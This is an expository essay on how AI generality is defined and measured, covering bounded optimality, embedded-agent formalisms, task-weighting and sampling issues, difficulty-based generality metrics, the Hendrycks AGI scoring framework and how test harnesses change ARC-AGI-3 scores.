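Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, provided such a score in 1995 with the idea of bounded optimality. In Orseau and Ring's summary, the definition starts with a particular machine and a set of environments, each with a probability. At every step the machine runs the agent's program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program continues its calculation in the next step. The bounded-optimal agent is the program with the highest average score over the environments among those the machine can run.

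This makes the ideal depend on the hardware. Suppose a machine has one second to answer each yes-or-no question, and a default answer is right half the time. One program takes half a second and is right 70% of the time, and another takes three seconds and is right 90% of the time. The faster program is better on this machine because the slower one always misses the deadline. On a machine four times as fast, the slower program takes 0.75 seconds and becomes the better choice.

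Some finite agent is always optimal in this sense. A machine with l bits of memory can hold at most 2^l different programs, so at least one of them has the highest score. The impossibility results about total generality don't apply, because the program doesn't have to succeed everywhere.

Finding the best program is much harder. Even with only 300 bits of memory, there are about 10^90 candidates. Orseau and Ring note that if the environments have weights like those in Legg and Hutter's measure, the definition is also uncomputable, even though the agent it picks out is an ordinary program that would run on the machine.

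Bounded optimality does not make an agent general. If every environment is a game of chess, the optimal agent is a chess program. One agent is more general than another only in the sense that it performs better on average over a set of environments that someone has chosen to be broad.

### When the environment runs the agent

Russell's definition still keeps the agent's computer separate from the world. A real agent's memory and processor are physical objects that other things can alter or destroy. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that ignores this may behave in very risky ways, so they make the agent part of the environment, in two steps.

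In the first step, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. This gives a simple proof that no agent is best in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to an agent with that code and a reward of 1 to every other agent. Legg's defeating sequence exploits a predictor's guesses, but the rewards in this environment don't depend on what the agent does. Two agents that always act alike can receive opposite rewards because their code is different, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help the one that gets 0.

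In the second step, the environment also carries out the agent's calculations. An agent is now a pattern of bits π₁ that programmers place in the world at the start, and everything after that follows from how the world works. Orseau and Ring define the value of a history as

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum covers every possible next state πₜ of the agent, and ρ gives the probability that the environment produces it. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the history is so far. The weights γₜ determine how much each moment counts and add up to 1. The last V is the value of everything that happens later. The optimal agent is the starting pattern of at most l bits with the highest V.

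The formula contains no actions or observations, because these are now changes in the world. It also needs no time limit, since the environment determines how much the agent can compute. It does need a length limit, l, because the best starting pattern might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the length of the largest program the programmers are prepared to write, though the agent can grow beyond it afterwards.

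Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small block of cells that includes a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside the block can destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them.

Which starting pattern is best can depend on the weights given to each step. Suppose one pattern keeps the heart alive for exactly three steps, while another is equally likely to lose it at once or keep it alive forever. If the steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first pattern has an expected score of 0.875 and the second 0.5. If only the first hundred steps count, and they count equally, the expected scores are 0.03 and 0.5.

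There are finitely many patterns of at most l bits, so again a finite agent can be optimal. Orseau and Ring's equation represents the goal of getting the best result from a program of limited length. They say it "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build AGI, but the two goals can differ. If ρ describes a predictable world, the best starting pattern may be a simple device that does one thing well. The optimal agent has to be general only if the chosen ρ and u make the future varied enough to require it, and the equation does not specify either.

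### Bennett on bodies and interpreters

Michael Timothy Bennett agrees that software shouldn't be judged apart from the world. In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, he expresses the success of an AI as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour succeeded. Changing f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same. For example, a program that steers a robot well will steer it into a wall if an engineer swaps the wires to the left and right wheels.

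Bennett concludes that claims about the intelligence of software by itself are pointless. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He sees the same mistake in measures based on Kolmogorov complexity, because they depend on the reference machine.

Bennett proposes that a learner should choose the weakest rule that meets its requirements, meaning the least specific one, instead of the one with the shortest description. For example, if the learner has to accept the numbers 3 and 5 and reject 4, the rules "3 or 5" and "odd numbers" both work, but Bennett would prefer "odd numbers" because it allows many more possibilities. He argues that simple rules often work well because, in a system with a limited vocabulary that has adapted to make accurate predictions, simple expressions tend to stand for weak rules. In experiments on binary arithmetic,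 choosing weak rules improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing simple ones. Arithmetic is a narrow test, so it is unclear how much the method would help elsewhere.

The choice of language also matters for weakness. "Any number except 4" is weaker than "odd numbers", and a learner that can express it would have to prefer it. Bennett answers that the language isn't arbitrary, because an agent's body and surroundings determine what it can express. This makes the measure less arbitrary for an existing agent, but anyone who designs a new agent still has to choose its body.

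Bennett proposes ranking one system above another only when it completes all the same tasks and more. Under that ranking, there may be no best system unless size is limited. If one machine can store a thousand phone numbers, a second with room for those and one more can do everything the first can and an extra task, and a third can beat the second in the same way. Bennett describes the possible bodies as an infinite space that designers have to search by trial and error. His definition of AGI requires a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, not the best possible system. Scientists are finite, so finite resources don't rule this out.

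## How systems can be compared by generality

Two systems can be ranked by generality even if neither is fully general. Bennett's rule ranks one system above another only if it completes all the same tasks and more. The rule also works for graded scores, where system A dominates system B if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A's average score is then at least as high as B's however the tasks are weighted. If B does better on even one task, giving that task nearly all the weight puts B ahead. A ranking by average score therefore holds for every choice of weights only if one system dominates the other.

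### Two systems and five ways to rank them

Suppose testers try two systems on translation, programming and planning. System A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and system B scores 0.6 on each. Neither dominates the other, so the order depends on how the testers combine the scores:

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Mean with half the weight on planning and a quarter on each of the others | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
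| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Share of families above 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |
| Share of families above 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |

If planning has weight w and the other two families share the remaining weight, A's average is 0.9 − 0.8w, so B has the higher average when w exceeds 0.375.

Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on how the testers group the tasks. If they split planning into short-term and long-term planning, and each system scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole, A's equal-weight mean falls to 0.5 and B takes the lead, although neither system has changed.

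Sometimes the intended use determines how to compare the systems. A job that needs all three skills may fail if the system lacks one, which is a reason to compare their lowest scores. Someone with separate translation, programming and planning jobs could give the first two to A and the third to B, without needing an overall ranking.

### Measuring an average over unlimited tasks

Three families are easy to handle, but general intelligence is supposed to cover far more. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) remark in passing that the set of tasks is usually undefined or infinite. As a result, they say, definitions of general intelligence tend to be vague, incomputable or "unquantifiable in degree". They don't try to prove this.

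Two models can be compared on a stated set of tasks. One is more general than the other if it reaches a minimum score on more tasks and scores at least as high as the other on every task where the other reaches that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, system B passes in three task families and system A in two, but in translation B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.9. Neither is therefore more general under this rule, which, like dominance, leaves many pairs unranked.

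Jiang and colleagues also claim that a system that keeps becoming more general will eventually overtake any system that doesn't. Their definition doesn't guarantee this if the number of tasks is unlimited. A system that learned a new language every year forever but never matched a chess program at chess would never count as more general than the chess program.

An infinite set of tasks doesn't prevent anyone from measuring an average, just as the endless supply of possible tosses doesn't prevent anyone from measuring a coin's bias. Evaluators can state a distribution and draw n tasks from it at random. If scores run from 0 to 1, the probability that the sample average is more than ε away from the true average is at most

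2e^(−2nε²).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of tasks in the distribution. With 1,000 sampled tasks, the sample average is within 0.05 of the true average at least 98% of the time. Comparing two systems with close scores takes a larger sample. Under equal weights, A leads B by only 0.033, and by a similar formula, about 6,600 tasks are enough to measure the difference to within 0.033 with 95% confidence.

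The result applies only to the stated distribution, and even there it can miss rare failures. If a family of tasks has a total weight of one in ten thousand, about 90% of samples of 1,000 tasks will contain none of them, so a system could fail on the whole family without anyone noticing.

### Random programs as tests

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) applied this kind of sampling to Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights every computable environment by its simplicity. They generated programs from random bits and used each one as an environment. Short programs come up most often, so simpler environments get more weight without any need to calculate K. An older test that calculated complexities had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

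They wrote the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that produces random symbols. Because of the halting problem, they couldn't always tell which programs would run forever, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in a turn. This limit makes the test practical but excludes environments that take longer to compute. One bit in each program determines whether its rewards are all negated, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

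Legg and Veness compared several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. The most sophisticated was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. It ranked first in trials of 100,000 turns, but simpler agents beat it in shorter trials because its detailed model of the world took longer to learn. The order of the other agents stayed the same.

Two systems' scores can also cross as they are given more computation. For example, one program might answer 60% of questions from a stored table and never improve. Another might search for answers and get 10% right with one second per question, plus 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in time. The table would score higher until the limit reached about 28 hours per question, and the search would score higher after that. A test that allows a minute per question would therefore rank the programs in the opposite order from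 a test that allows a week.

Small changes to the BF machine, such as using more symbols, didn't alter the results much. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one language, and a very different one could still change the ranking. Many of the longer environments, around 30 symbols, also seemed incomprehensible to them. A good score on such tasks may not predict much about performance on tasks people care about. They suggest that a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would be closer to the real world, though much harder to build.

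SuperARC, a test that Hector Zenil and colleagues published in 2025, also starts from algorithmic probability. The test-taker must continue a sequence or give a program that generates it, and a program that merely prints the sequence symbol by symbol earns less credit. Zenil and colleagues estimate how simple a short sequence is by running a huge number of small Turing machines and counting how many produce it. In their tests, a method based on these estimates beat language models on short binary sequences. But choosing which small Turing machines to run means choosing a reference machine, and that choice matters most for short sequences. The winning method also used the same notion of simplicity as the test.

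### Separating generality from ability

A system's average score across tasks reflects both how much it can do and how evenly it does it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by accounting for each task's difficulty. Under this measure, an agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. That level can be low, so an assistant that handles every easy request and no hard ones would qualify.

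They plot the share of tasks that an agent solves, ψ(h), against difficulty h. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under this curve. The spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh,

and generality is 1/S. M grows when more of the agent's successes are on difficult tasks, so for a given capability an agent is less general if it misses easy tasks and solves hard ones.

For example, three agents can each have a capability of 5 on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 but differ in generality. The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty, which gives a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. The third solves only the tasks harder than 5, and its generality is about 0.14. All three have the same average score if the tasks are distributed evenly across the difficulties.

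Fully general agents in this sense are easy to rank. Each solves every task up to its own limit, so the more capable of any two dominates the other by solving every task the other solves.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a rescaled version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent that does equally well at every difficulty. They gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people. The average generality was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The correlation between generality and capability was only 0.03, so a person's capability at the mazes was almost no help in predicting their generality.

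In another comparison, 48 people and 12 programs worked on series of letters. The measure of difficulty combined the length of a program that produces the series with the time that program takes. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. These programs solved some hard series of the kind they were designed for but missed easier series with other patterns.

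The choice of difficulty measure can change the ranking, just as the choice of weights can. The researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. They first counted a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured difficulty by the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine.

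### Scoring AI on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from research on human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. The paper's framework adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to go together. The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

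| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in each of the ten domains, so it dominates GPT-4 at this level of detail. No weighting of the domains would put GPT-4 ahead.

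The totals are less reliable because they depend on how abilities are grouped and which ones are included. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and his coauthors had merged these two domains and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. They also left out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch. Adding six more domains to the original ten, each with a score of zero, would reduce GPT-5's total to 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score with only five domains, one of them sensory and motor, and scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

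In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points for it even if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say a system with a 90% total but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. That comparison supports using the lowest score instead of the average, which would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 both a zero.

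One clear advantage of the framework is that a theory of human abilities fixed its domains in advance, so nobody can drop a domain after seeing that a favoured system does badly in it (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). But the same paper distinguishes breadth across domains from the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the framework doesn't require that ability.

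In August 2026 the project's web page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% measures a 2025 system and does not show how current systems would score.

### Learning new games

High scores across many domains might come mainly from training on similar questions. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much practice it gets, and how different the new tasks are. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also uses speed of learning as its measure.

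Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of learning. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. People solved all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that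 the average human tester scored 48% by this formula.

No leading model reached 1% at the launch. Models play through a harness, the software that passes them information about the game and controls what they can remember. The Decoder reports that in one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the knowledge behind the first score came from the people who built the harness.

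A harness can greatly affect a model's score even if it contains no information about the games. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 used the official harness and played a different set of games, so the two figures don't show which model is better. Chollet responded that general-purpose settings available to all users are acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but harnesses built for the test are not.

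### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of how much the conditions can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the foundation that runs the tests, compares two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. These are some of the results on games that the public can't see, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

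| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

On the Standard harness, reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 percentage points. On the Provider Adapter, it changes the score by only about 3 points, so extra reasoning adds little once the model can keep its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

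Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives models from different companies the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

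Comparisons with people also depend on the measure. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. If the measure is cost, the human figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game, but the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity, roughly 19,000 times less.

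ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Scores may not even carry over to other puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on a private test called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results would be consistent with Anthropic having trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, but they can't prove that it did.

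### What a report on generality must state

A report on a system's generality has to begin by stating what distribution the tasks came from, who chose it, and whether the testers fixed it before they saw any results. The report should also give the number of tasks and the score for each task family, along with any total, so that readers can judge the sampling error and apply their own weights. It should state any pass mark or measure of difficulty used, because either can change how systems rank.

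A comparison of generality must state the resource budget, as Majumdar's definition requires. For a language model, this includes the harness and the reasoning setting. If the systems' ranking might change with the budget, results at several budgets are more useful than results at one. Anyone who claims that one system is more general than another must test both on the same tasks under the same conditions, or explain why a difference is fair.

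Finally, a claim about learning should come with a description of what the system had learned before the test. ARC Prize's report on Astra gives the harness, the reasoning setting, the cost and the human comparison, but not how much Astra was trained on similar games. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 62.7% came from learning during the test and how much from earlier training.
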